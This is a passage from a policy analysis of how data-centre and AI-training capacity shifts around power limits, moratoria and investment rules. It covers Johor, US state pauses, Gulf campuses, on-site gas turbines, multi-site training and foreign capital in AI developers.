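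The timing fits this explanation better than the moratorium. Washington restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022, ChatGPT appeared a month later, and Johor's rapid growth followed. But Singapore could still have contributed, because a Chinese company that went to Johor because Singapore was full also counts as a case of relocation.

Malaysian policy alone can't explain the growth of data centres in Johor. The Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, has the same national tax incentives and the same electricity company as Johor, but it is several hours' drive from Singapore. It had a long head start and absorbed much of the demand that Singapore first turned away. By the end of 2024, however, it had 107 MW of data centre capacity running, compared with 397 MW in Johor.

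Batam, an Indonesian island across the sea from Singapore, also stood to gain from the moratorium. In mid-2025 its data-centre pipeline was just over 460 MW, about a twelfth of Johor's. This suggests that being near a city that restricts data centres isn't enough to attract them on Johor's scale either. Johor also had land, cheap electricity and a government that helped with grid connections. The comparison is rough, because Batam is farther from Singapore than Johor is, much smaller and dependent on undersea cables, but it suggests that Singapore's limit and Malaysia's favourable conditions each increased the other's effect on Johor's growth.

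A rough calculation suggests that Singapore's share of Asia-Pacific data centre capacity has fallen. The region's operating capacity was 11.6 GW in mid-2024 and 12.6 GW a year later. It was due to pass 14 GW by the end of 2025, according to W.Media's *Thailand surged 200%, Malaysia 70% in planned capacity in H1 2025* (2025). Cushman & Wakefield's *APAC Data Centre Update* (2026) reports that about 1.4 GW more opened in the first half of 2026. That implies roughly 15.4 GW, a rise of about a third in two years. If Singapore had kept pace, its 985 MW would have become about 1,305 MW, or 190 MW more than Knight Frank counts.

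Johor added 879 MW in those two years. Even if Singapore's entire shortfall went there, it would explain only about a fifth of that growth. If Singapore would otherwise have grown twice as fast as the region, the share would be nearly three-fifths. A higher rate is plausible, since only 1% of Singapore's rentable data-centre space was vacant in mid-2024. However, Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies* puts Singapore's running capacity at 1.4 GW, which would mean it has kept pace with the region. The calculation also leaves out companies that Singapore turned away before 2024 and that have kept expanding in Johor.

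The leakage rate could still be close to 100%, because Johor has built far more than Singapore plausibly lost. The rate was probably much lower during the moratorium, because so little had opened in Johor by then.

Moving to Johor also seems to have saved money. Cushman & Wakefield reports that land, power and construction all cost less there than in Singapore, which implies a cost premium below 1. Malaysia revised its electricity tariffs in July 2025, which may raise data centres' electricity bills by 10 to 14%. Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre in Epoch AI's American model, so the increase would add about 1% to the total.

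The credit-rating agency Fitch, quoted in Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026), says Singapore's 200 MW award fell well short of what applicants wanted and expects much of the unmet demand to shift to Johor. At its recent pace, Johor adds 200 MW in about five and a half months. Fitch also warns that new projects there face a growing risk of delay because power and equipment are getting harder to get.

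### The American pauses of 2026

Developers have many more places to move to in the United States than around Singapore, but a growing number of those places are restricting data centres. New York became the first state to do so in July, with its pause of up to a year on sites of 50 MW or more. Projects seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections were waiting there at the time, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), though that figure includes other large users of electricity.

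In April, Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Maine did abolish its tax incentives for data centres, which could also send developers elsewhere.

Texas matters far more to the industry than either. Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid approvals and state permits in August, and widened the pause in September. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* reports that Oregon's governor asked the regulator to stop issuing permits in October.

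After the November elections, Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised a pause or already imposed one. These states hold 158.6 GW of planned data centre capacity, or 41% of the national total.

| States | Planned capacity | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 GW | 23% |
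| Ohio | 21.9 GW | 6% |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | 5% |
| Six other states where the governor or governor-elect backs a pause | 28.1 GW | 7% |
| States where the winner wants other changes, such as to tax breaks | 69.2 GW | 18% |
| All other states | About 159 GW | 41% |

Most of the winning candidates promised to pause construction until their states had written new rules, and several will have to deal with legislatures that the other party controls. In Ohio, for example, governor-elect Amy Acton wants data centres to use union labour, cover all their utility costs and supply their own power before they can go ahead. She hasn't said whether she would impose these conditions by executive order.

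Counties and cities are restricting data centres too. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict them. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that in November voters approved, or were on track to approve, 46 more local measures, at least 17 of which ban large sites outright.

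Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centres, has paused approvals for 12 months. The pause also covers electrical substations (Cornfield, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026). Memphis, the home of Colossus 2, considered a one-year moratorium but chose a shorter pause (BD+C, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

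The 41% figure overstates how much computing these states could stop soon. It implies that developers have plans for about 387 GW nationwide. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. At Colossus 2's ratio of 1,180 H100 equivalents per megawatt, those chips would need about 19.5 GW, so the planned sites could hold about 20 years of chip production at that rate. Many of the sites will never open, whatever governors do, and some are probably the same project being discussed in several places.

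Another 56.7 GW is already under construction, and Thomas considers it less exposed because the promised pauses target new projects. That is enough capacity for nearly three years of Nvidia's chip output at the 2026 rate, though Google's and Amazon's chips will need some of it and so will ordinary servers. Still, a one-year pause on new approvals may have little effect on the supply of computing until after the pause ends.

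Investors appear to expect more serious consequences. Two days after the election, the S&P 500 fell by more than 4% and the Nasdaq 100, which has more technology companies, fell by 6.4%. But share prices reflect profits expected many years ahead, and investors were also reacting to the prospect of wider regulation, so the fall is a poor measure of how much construction the pauses will prevent.

### Whether American projects have moved

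There is very little evidence that projects have moved from states with a data centre pause to states without one. Thomas, whose company tracks individual data centres, expects projects that haven't started construction to face delays, but names none that has moved. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) mentions two New Hampshire projects that developers cancelled amid local opposition, but doesn't say whether those developers built elsewhere.

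Some projects may still have moved. The state pauses are all recent, and the election was only a month ago. Developers also have good reasons to keep quiet about a change of location, and a developer studying sites in four states can drop one without announcing it. Researchers would have to follow particular customers and their grid applications across state lines and show that a company didn't already prefer the second site.

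Developers' responses to ordinary power shortages give some indirect evidence of how they would respond to legal limits on power. Cushman & Wakefield finds that builders in Asia are moving beyond established hubs to outlying places and new markets where electricity is easier to get. American developers have responded to long waits for the grid partly by generating power on site. This suggests that developers would move to avoid a lasting ban, but it doesn't show how many would move to avoid a one-year pause.

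### Moving to the Gulf

If power limits rule out enough American states, developers may look abroad. Some of the largest planned sites are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, about four times the size of Colossus 2. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 GW of it, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed AI company Humain set a target of 1.9 GW by 2030. As in Johor, such targets are a poor guide to how much capacity is operating.

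American power limits can't have caused the plans for the Gulf campuses, which came more than a year before New York's pause. Gulf governments wanted AI industries of their own and had the money to attract them. The campuses could still take projects that American states turn away, as Johor took demand from Singapore, among other places.

Developers can avoid power limits by building data centres in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates only if the US government allows advanced chips to be exported there. Exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to either country since 2023. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42, which is behind a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Nvidia's 72-chip racks draw about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 35,000 chips would need about 70 MW,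 or 1.4% of the campus's planned power. Filling the campus would take around 2.5 million chips.

A developer that moves to the Gulf or Malaysia to escape a power limit becomes subject to US chip rules. Nearly all of these sites would use American chips, so the US government could restrict relocation abroad without the host country's agreement. It has shown little sign of wanting to do this to American companies.

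### When moving stops working

The 12 GW of data centres planned in New York is about 3% of the planned national total. If all of it moved, the other states would have to take on only about 3% more. If the nine states with a pause on data centres, or a promise of one, turned everything away, the rest would have to take on 69% more. If the states that want to change their tax breaks and other rules also turned everything away, the remaining states would have to take on 144% more.

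The remaining states could have enough sites for the displaced data centres, because many more are planned than the chips can fill, but grid connections limit how many projects can move. Each project needs a connection by a certain date, and utilities can build only so many at a time. The carbon leakage models discussed earlier show a similar pattern, with less leakage when a policy covers more of the world's emissions.

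A federal pause would prevent relocation within the country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to impose one, and Frank Pallone, the most senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has endorsed the idea. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, reported in July that the idea had yet to win broad support among congressional Democrats. Opponents in both parties argue that a pause would give China an advantage. This leakage argument holds only if China has the chips to use the opportunity.

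Host countries can also run short of power or become unwilling to take more data centres. In Johor, only 0.7% of rentable data-centre space is vacant. Even if that rate applied to all 1,110 MW there, only about 8 MW would be available, while the 100,000-chip cluster in the first worked example needs 138 MW. A developer that wants to move there must therefore build its own space, and power is getting scarcer. By December 2024, data centres had applied for more than 11 GW across Malaysia, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity.

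Much of that demand is for power that data centres have contracted but are not using. In the same month, 38 Malaysian projects had contracts for up to 5.9 GW and were drawing 405 MW, according to TechRepublic. But a utility has to plan for the power it has promised, so unused contracts can still delay new projects. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie judged in June 2026 that Johor had enough generation for the near term and that the main constraint was the network of power lines.

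Johor's government has also become more selective. It rejected about 30% of applications between June and October 2024, largely because operators hadn't shown they would use resources sustainably. In late 2025 it banned the two types of data centre that use the most water. AsiaOne describes protests in southern Johor in 2026 as the first of their kind in Malaysia.

Water may be easier to save than power. Operators of Johor's 19 operating data centres asked for 73 million litres a day and got 21 million, about 1% of the state's treated water, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output*. AMRO estimates that water-intensive cooling needs 4.2 million litres a day per 100 MW, which would be about 47 million for Johor. The centres run on less than half of that, either because they have better cooling or aren't yet at full load.

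As Malaysia tightened its rules, an analyst at the property company Savills told Reuters in July 2026 that interest in Thailand was growing. Pinsent Masons reports that by September the Thai authorities had temporarily halted the construction and approval of many data centres while they wrote national standards for power and water. Developers had turned to both countries after Singapore's moratorium began seven years earlier, and both were now imposing limits.

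However, those limits may affect AI last. In February 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the country had for one to two years been limiting approvals for non-AI data centres because of their demand for electricity and water, while still giving priority to AI projects. A host country that is short of power can make room for AI by turning away ordinary cloud storage and web services, so a limit on data centres in general may cut AI computing by a smaller share than it cuts data-centre power.

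## Generating power on site and splitting a run across sites

A developer facing a power limit can also stay where it is. Its options depend on whether the rule limits the electricity a site draws from the grid, the size of a single site, or the total power one company uses. The developer can get around a limit on grid power by generating power on site, and a limit on site size by splitting a training run between smaller sites. More efficient chips provide more computing under any of these limits.

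Developers have already tried all of these responses, mostly because they were short of electricity. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), engineers at Meta, describe power as a tighter bottleneck for AI data centres than chip supply.

### Power without the grid

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that requests for American grid connections of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. A developer near a gas pipeline can generate its own electricity instead of waiting. Gas turbines work like jet engines, and small ones can be delivered on trailers. Piston engines come in smaller units, which makes it easier to match output to demand. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, so they should get air permits more easily.

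Batteries can help a data centre get a grid connection, even though they generate no power. Utilities build grids for peak demand, which lasts only a few hours at a time. Epoch AI cites research that found room for another 76 GW on the US grid if new data centres drew less power from it for about 22 hours a year. A battery could keep the chips running during those hours.

If a small turbine converts a third of the gas's energy into electricity and gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel costs about $41 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Turbines, maintenance, pollution controls and spare units add to that. Epoch AI's cost model uses an industrial grid price of $83 per MWh. Electricity is only about 7% of an AI data centre's yearly cost, so paying twice the grid price would raise the total by about 7%, and paying three times the grid price would raise it by about 14%.

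How much power a site can generate for itself depends partly on gas supply. Epoch AI notes that generating gigawatts off the grid requires major infrastructure, such as a large pipeline, and in October 2025 it knew of no AI data centre that planned to generate more than one gigawatt this way. Developers generally use on-site power as a stopgap until they get a grid connection, and some avoid it altogether. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose a site near Atlanta for its reliable grid supply, so it could omit on-site generation for its AI chips and open sooner.

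### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has relied heavily on its own turbines. Its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, started with off-grid power. By October 2025 it was running on grid power and using its own generators at peak times.

For the larger Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi requires no air permit for mobile generators that run less than a year, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the state's regulator accepted the turbines as mobile because each sat on a trailer, and as temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

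| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's regulator tells xAI that the turbines need no air permit |
| August to December 2025 | xAI installs turbines at Southaven, according to the later lawsuit |
| April 2026 | The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sues over at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW |
| June 2026 | The US Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the case; court filings now put the number of turbines at 57 |
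| 19 October 2026 | The court rules against the Justice Department |
| 30 October 2026 | The court refuses xAI's own request to dismiss the case |

If the NAACP's count is right, xAI had about half a gigawatt of generating capacity within nine months of the regulator's letter. Fifty-seven turbines of the same average size would provide about 1,045 MW, nearly four-fifths of the roughly 1,350 MW that Colossus 2 would now need at full load, including cooling.

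According to the Mississippi Free Press, the Justice Department argued that the lawsuit threatened national security because the plant powers AI that supports military operations. Judge Debra Brown let the case continue. She ruled that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* adds that the Environmental Protection Agency had also ruled that such turbines need permits before they run. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, which wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose penalties.

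The rulings so far don't shut down any turbines. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for a whole year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, or around 12% of the yearly cost of a data centre the size of Colossus 2. The actual penalty could be far smaller. An order to stop the turbines would hurt xAI much more, but the company has already had more than a year of computing that it might otherwise have had to wait for.

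The turbines also affect people who live nearby. The NAACP says the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged figure for the plant as over 5,000 tons. Residents have brought a separate lawsuit over the noise.

### Why a divided run needs a network

A developer can get around a limit on the size of a site, such as New York's 50 MW threshold, by building several sites below the limit and training one model across all of them. On-site generation doesn't help with this kind of limit.

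In the usual method, called data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the training data. From each batch, a site calculates a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for each parameter. The sites average their gradients and all apply the same corrections, so their copies stay identical. Without this exchange, the developer would end up with several different, poorly trained models.

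A model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, has a gradient of about 1.3 terabytes if each parameter's correction takes 16 bits. Neighbouring sites have to exchange roughly that much after every batch, which may take only a few seconds to process. Every 1,000 km of fibre adds a delay of about 5 milliseconds.

Sites can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many batches, then combines its changes with those of the other sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can process up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold. Sites can also send one part of the model at a time while the chips keep working, and round each number they send to 4 bits.

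These savings come with a loss of training efficiency that grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight with DiLoCo affects the model as much as losing a third of the training compute.

### Experiments and company practice

Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first in one data centre in Chicago and then with the chips split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The sites exchanged updates after every batch. The split run kept over 96% of the original speed, and the share of the chips' peak speed that it used fell from 51% to 49%.

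In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they simulated training on 8,192 H100s split between two sites. Training took about 26 times as long with the sites 1,000 km apart as with them 0.3 km apart. The simulated sites synchronised separately for each layer of the model, so the fibre delay occurred many times per batch. Nvidia's software first reduces the traffic within each site, then sends much of the rest while the chips are computing.

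Nvidia's measurement covers only two sites, but it is better evidence of what a developer can achieve than the simulation by Papavasileiou and colleagues. They work for the fibre manufacturer Corning, and their paper recommends a faster type of fibre. Even in their simulation, sites less than 10 km apart lost almost nothing, so a developer could get around a site limit by building in neighbouring towns.

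Google DeepMind has tested training over much slower connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The training ran more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for the conventional one. In a separate comparison, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on standard tests, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained ones. Even a gap this small can represent a substantial loss of compute, because scores rise slowly as compute grows.

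*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also tested chips that were available only part of the time, as they might be if a developer had spare power at night. Temporarily quadrupling the number of chip groups cut training time to 62% of the original, compared with 80% for conventional training. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model of more than 100 billion parameters over slow links with negligible loss of quality.

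The largest companies already have networks for splitting a training run across sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire describes as roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. It laid over 120,000 miles of new fibre in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes a network of sites working on one training job, but the company hasn't published how much splitting the job slows training.

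OpenAI trains models at Fairwater and at its site in Abilene, Texas, though it doesn't say that any single run uses both. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained across several locations.

Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites, because a site can generate trial answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2, a run organised by the start-up Prime Intellect, combined answers from more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, splitting a run becomes less of a disadvantage.

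### A 500 MW run under a 50 MW limit

Suppose a rule caps each site at 50 MW of IT power and a developer wants to use 500 MW for one run. Ten sites would be enough if splitting the run didn't slow it down. If splitting reduces the speed by 4%, as in Nvidia's test, the developer needs 521 MW to make up for the loss, and therefore 11 sites.

At Colossus 2's ratio, 500 MW supports about 590,000 H100e, which could perform 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI has worked out a plan for a 10 GW run. Scaling down its assumptions gives a model with about 15 trillion parameters that finishes a batch roughly every 10 seconds. To exchange updates in half a second, or 5% of that time, each link between neighbouring sites must carry

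15 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bits / 0.5 seconds = 4.8 × 10^14 bits a second,

or 480 terabits a second in each direction. That is more than twice the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Less frequent exchanges need far less.

| How the sites exchange updates | Capacity of each link |
|---|---|
| After every batch, within half a second | 480 terabits a second |
| After every 100 batches, within 50 seconds | 4.8 terabits a second |
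| Every 100 batches, sending one part of the model at a time | 240 gigabits a second |
| The same, with 4 bits per parameter | 60 gigabits a second |

Even the fastest network would be cheap compared with the data centres. At Epoch AI's prices, a 1,000 km ring connecting the 11 sites would cost about $54 million for buried cable and $5 million for switches, together 0.3% of the roughly $20 billion cost of the data centres and chips. Epoch AI's own plan would link 23 sites over 4,800 km for $410 million, adding less than 1% to construction costs and slowing training by at most 5%.

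A well-funded developer therefore has little reason to accept the losses from less frequent exchanges. A third of the computing in this example would be worth over $6 billion, about a hundred times the price of the network. The slower methods are more useful to developers that can't get permission to lay cable or don't want anyone to notice it.

The developer's main obstacles are getting 11 building permits, 11 grid connections and permission to lay cable between the sites. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses for such reasons and to split runs only when they can't get enough power in one place. However, utilities can often supply smaller connections sooner and with less new equipment.

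### More computing from each megawatt

The faster chips improve in efficiency, the more they loosen a power limit. The table compares three generations of Nvidia hardware, using power figures that include the rest of the server. The A100 figure is based on the assumption that its server adds the same proportion of power as the H100's.

| Chip | In volume from | 16-bit speed per kilowatt (trillion operations a second) | Speed per kilowatt at 8 bits, where available |
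|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 430 | 430 (16-bit only) |
| H100 | 2022 | 780 | 1,550 |
| GB200 | 2025 | 1,240 | 2,480 |

At 16-bit precision, computing per kilowatt rose 2.9-fold in about five years, or 24% a year. For developers that also switched to 8-bit arithmetic, it rose 5.8-fold, or 42% a year. At these rates, the amount of computing a developer can do under a fixed power limit doubles every two to three years. Huawei's systems draw more than twice as much power per operation as Nvidia's, so developers that have to use them get less than half as much computing from the same limit.

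Faster chips aren't always more efficient. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the newer GB300 system trains up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale, but part of the gain comes from letting each chip draw more power.

Most of the efficiency gains would have happened without a power rule, so the rule's leakage rate includes only the extra computing that a developer gains by replacing chips earlier than planned. Suppose a developer with one gigawatt of H100s replaces them all with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Its computing rises from about 785,000 to 1.18 million H100e. If the new servers and networking cost $26 billion, each additional H100e costs about $65,000, roughly twice as much as at a new site with the same chips. The extra cost falls if the developer can sell the old chips or move them somewhere with spare power.

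A fixed power limit can also become more restrictive even as chips improve, because developers want more power each year. Epoch AI expects the power demand of the largest training runs to grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year. If a limit matched a developer's needs when it took effect, three years later the developer would have less than a tenth of the power it wanted, while its chips would be only about two to three times as efficient as before.

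### Which power rule resists all three responses

A rule is harder to get around if it counts all the power a company uses, including power from its own generators and at sites it rents.

| What the rule limits | On-site generation | Splitting the run | More efficient chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power at one site | Gets around it | Gets around it | Provide more computing |
| Total power at one site | No help | Gets around it | Provide more computing |
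| One company's total power, fixed | No help | No help | Provide more computing |
| One company's total power, reduced as chips improve | No help | No help | Roughly cancelled out |

The power limit would have to fall by 19% to 30% a year to cancel out the efficiency gains in the chip table. Officials would have to guess the rate in advance or keep revising it. A limit on computing would avoid this problem, but officials would have to count chips and track their use instead of reading electricity meters. Better training methods could still produce stronger models under either limit.

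Companies could also try to divide their power use between subsidiaries or partners. The US rule on renting chips abroad deals with a similar problem by counting linked data centres together. That works well if a run needs links that carry hundreds of terabits a second, because few businesses have them. Traffic of 60 gigabits a second would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary data-centre traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns of "compute structuring", where developers split their computing to stay below a regulatory threshold, and says that split training also makes large runs harder to detect.

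Hiding a leading run among thousands of small participants is further off. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. Compute for these internet-based projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs, but Epoch AI doubted that the projects could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

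## Replacing restricted capital with foreign and state money

No government has capped what a developer may spend on training AI. The closest rules restrict who may invest in whom, and governments adopted them mainly for national security. These rules close off some sources of money without limiting the total, so the evidence on how developers would respond to a cap is indirect. It comes from Chinese developers that have lost many potential American investors, and from American developers that have raised record sums from Gulf governments, suppliers and lenders although no rule forced them to.

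### American limits on investment in China

The US Treasury's outbound investment programme, which took effect on 2 January 2025, covers companies in China, Hong Kong and Macau, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published* (2024) explains. It bans some AI deals and only requires investors to report others, depending on the system's purpose and training compute. The ban covers most models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while the programme generally requires only a notification for those trained with between 10^23 and 10^25.

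These compute thresholds alone would not have stopped an American fund from investing in DeepSeek after V3, though the fund would have had to notify the Treasury. V3's final training run took about 4 × 10^24 operations, assuming 40% of peak speed. According to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), investors submitted about 100 notifications on AI and chips in the first 21 months. Nobody knows how many deals investors abandoned, or how much money those would have involved.

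Congress wrote the programme into law on 18 December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* notes that the Treasury got 450 days to issue new regulations, which gives it until 13 March 2027. The law firm Covington (2025) expected the existing rule to stay in force in the meantime. The Treasury published a proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December.

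The proposal is much stricter and would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single number to identify the advanced models.

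The Treasury also wants to stop companies from escaping the rule by moving their headquarters. The American firm Benchmark Capital invested in the Chinese start-up Manus, which later moved to Singapore, and the Treasury struggled to justify its review of the deal. The new rule would cover companies whose main business activities are in China, wherever they are headquartered, and companies that a Chinese person or government body can direct.

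Some American money could still reach companies covered by the proposed rule. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the proposal exempts many financial investments, including stock purchases. So an American fund barred from a company's private funding round could probably buy its shares once they trade on an exchange. That money would go to whoever sold the shares, but strong demand also raises the price at which the company can issue new ones.

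Investors from other countries are mostly free to take the Americans' place. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions, partly because American companies will complain that European rivals can make deals they can't.

### Where Chinese developers found money

DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released V3 in December 2024, a few days before the American rule took effect. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had financed the company through his hedge fund. DeepSeek has since raised about $23 billion in two rounds, nearly all of it apparently from within China.

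Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026 and raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang, the founder, supplied around 20 billion yuan. A large state semiconductor fund had been rumored as the lead investor, but Liang led the round himself, which helped him keep control of the company.

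State money played a bigger part in the second round. According to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026), DeepSeek favoured government and corporate funds and turned away funds that pool private individuals' money. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among its largest backers. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts the final total at nearly $16 billion and says some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

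Other Chinese developers have turned to the stock market or plan to.

| Company | Source of money | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder, large companies and state funds; may list in Shanghai in early 2027 | About $59 billion in June 2026; sought about $75 billion in October |
| Moonshot AI | Private investors; plans to list in early 2027 | $30 billion in June 2026; $50 billion by October |
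| Zhipu | Shares listed in Hong Kong | $95 billion in June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Shares listed in Hong Kong | $17.7 billion in June 2026 |

These valuations are what investors think the companies are worth, which is far more than the companies have raised. But a higher valuation lets a company raise the same sum by selling a smaller share. DeepSeek's $16 billion would be about a fifth of a company worth $75 billion, but more than half of one worth $30 billion.

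Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, argues that American pressure is fuelling this boom. That pressure may have encouraged Chinese state funds to invest. But AI companies worldwide raised record sums in the same months, including American ones not under this pressure, so much of the money would probably have arrived anyway. For the same reason, a leakage rate can't count all of DeepSeek's $23 billion as replacement for American capital. Calculating the rate would also require a good estimate of what American investors would have put in, and none exists.

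None of DeepSeek's backers named in these reports is a Gulf fund, perhaps because the largest Gulf investors have a lot to lose by financing a Chinese rival. They hold stakes in American developers, and their governments need American licences to import advanced chips.

A Chinese developer also gets less computing for its money than an American one. At $50,000 per H100e, including the data centre, $23 billion would pay for about 460,000 H100e. DeepSeek can't freely buy Nvidia chips at that price. If it used Huawei chips, at an estimated 2.2 times the cost per H100e, the same money would buy about 210,000 H100e. That is nearly a quarter of Huawei's output for 2026, which other buyers also want. For a leading Chinese developer, the limit on chips seems to matter much more than the limit on American capital.

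### Gulf funds in American and European developers

The most active Gulf investor in AI is MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund whose founding partners were the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that MGX joined large funding rounds at three competing American developers in 2026. The amounts below are totals for each round, and MGX's share is undisclosed.

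| Date | Developer | Size of round | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | Co-leader |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-leader |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Participant |

The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign fund that had already backed Anthropic, also invested in the company's May round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

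MGX said it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading in November, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at that price, so MGX's stake must be at least roughly 1.1% of the company. If MGX had bought all its shares at the May valuation of $965 billion, the stake would be nearly 3%. MGX also bought shares in the listing, which would add to the total.

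A stake of that size gives little formal power unless a contract adds to it, and the rights that MGX and the Qatari fund received don't seem to have been made public. Those rights also affect whether the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review the deals. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. If the company has sensitive technology, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes that bring a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. It usually can't review a purely passive stake.

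CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it cleared the Gulf investments or never had to review them. It evidently didn't block them, since the rounds closed and MGX later bought more. This suggests that Gulf states can supply large sums to American developers without much regulatory difficulty, at least while they accept small stakes and Washington is friendly to them.

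Some critics think accepting such money is a mistake. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) points out that an authoritarian monarchy owns part of Anthropic, even as the company argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The objection is more about principle than any known interference. Still, a developer that expects to need more money from the same fund next year has a reason to keep the fund's managers happy, even if the fund has no vote.

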